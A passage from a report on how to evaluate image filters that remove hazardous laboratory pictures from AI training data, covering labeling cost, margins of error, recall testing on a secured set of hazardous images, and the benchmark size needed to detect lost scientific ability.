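5. **Test scientific ability before and after.** The developer trains two small models that differ only in the filter, repeats this with several random starting points, and compares the models field by field.

The labeling would be manageable. If the filters removed 3,000 of 10,000 sampled pictures and three experts judged each one, they would make 9,000 judgments. At a minute each, that is 150 hours of work, not counting the pictures mixed in as a check.

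For a removal rate *p* measured on *n* pictures, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If the filter removes 300 of 1,000 glassware pictures, the removal rate is 30%, give or take 2.8 percentage points. With 100 pictures at the same rate, the margin would be 9 points. If the filter removes none of 1,000, the formula for the margin gives zero, which is misleading because the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

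Recall needs a separate test because hazardous pictures are rare. In the billion-picture example, the first filter left 50 hazardous pictures among the 996 million it kept, so a random sample of practical size would almost certainly miss them. Specialists could instead assemble a small test set of hazardous pictures under secure conditions, and the developer could publish the result without the pictures. If the filter caught 95 of 100, its true recall on pictures of that kind would probably lie between 89% and 98%. Edited pairs like those Piao and colleagues made would also help, because they show whether the filter reacts to the hazardous detail or to the laboratory around it.

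Step 5 is the most expensive, and a small test could easily miss a real loss. *LabOPBench* has 756 questions. On a test of that size with right-or-wrong scoring, the difference between two models that each score about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. In the previous section's example, losing 30% of a subject's pictures lowered the score by only 1.5 points, and detecting that would take about 8,500 questions. Comparing the models' answers question by question would reduce that number somewhat.

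The developer should also choose the test subjects before seeing which pictures the filter removed most. Otherwise the developer could select the ten worst categories by chance, or leave them out on purpose. The ImageNet experiment is a good reason to report both results, since its overall score did not reveal the drop in categories such as syringes.
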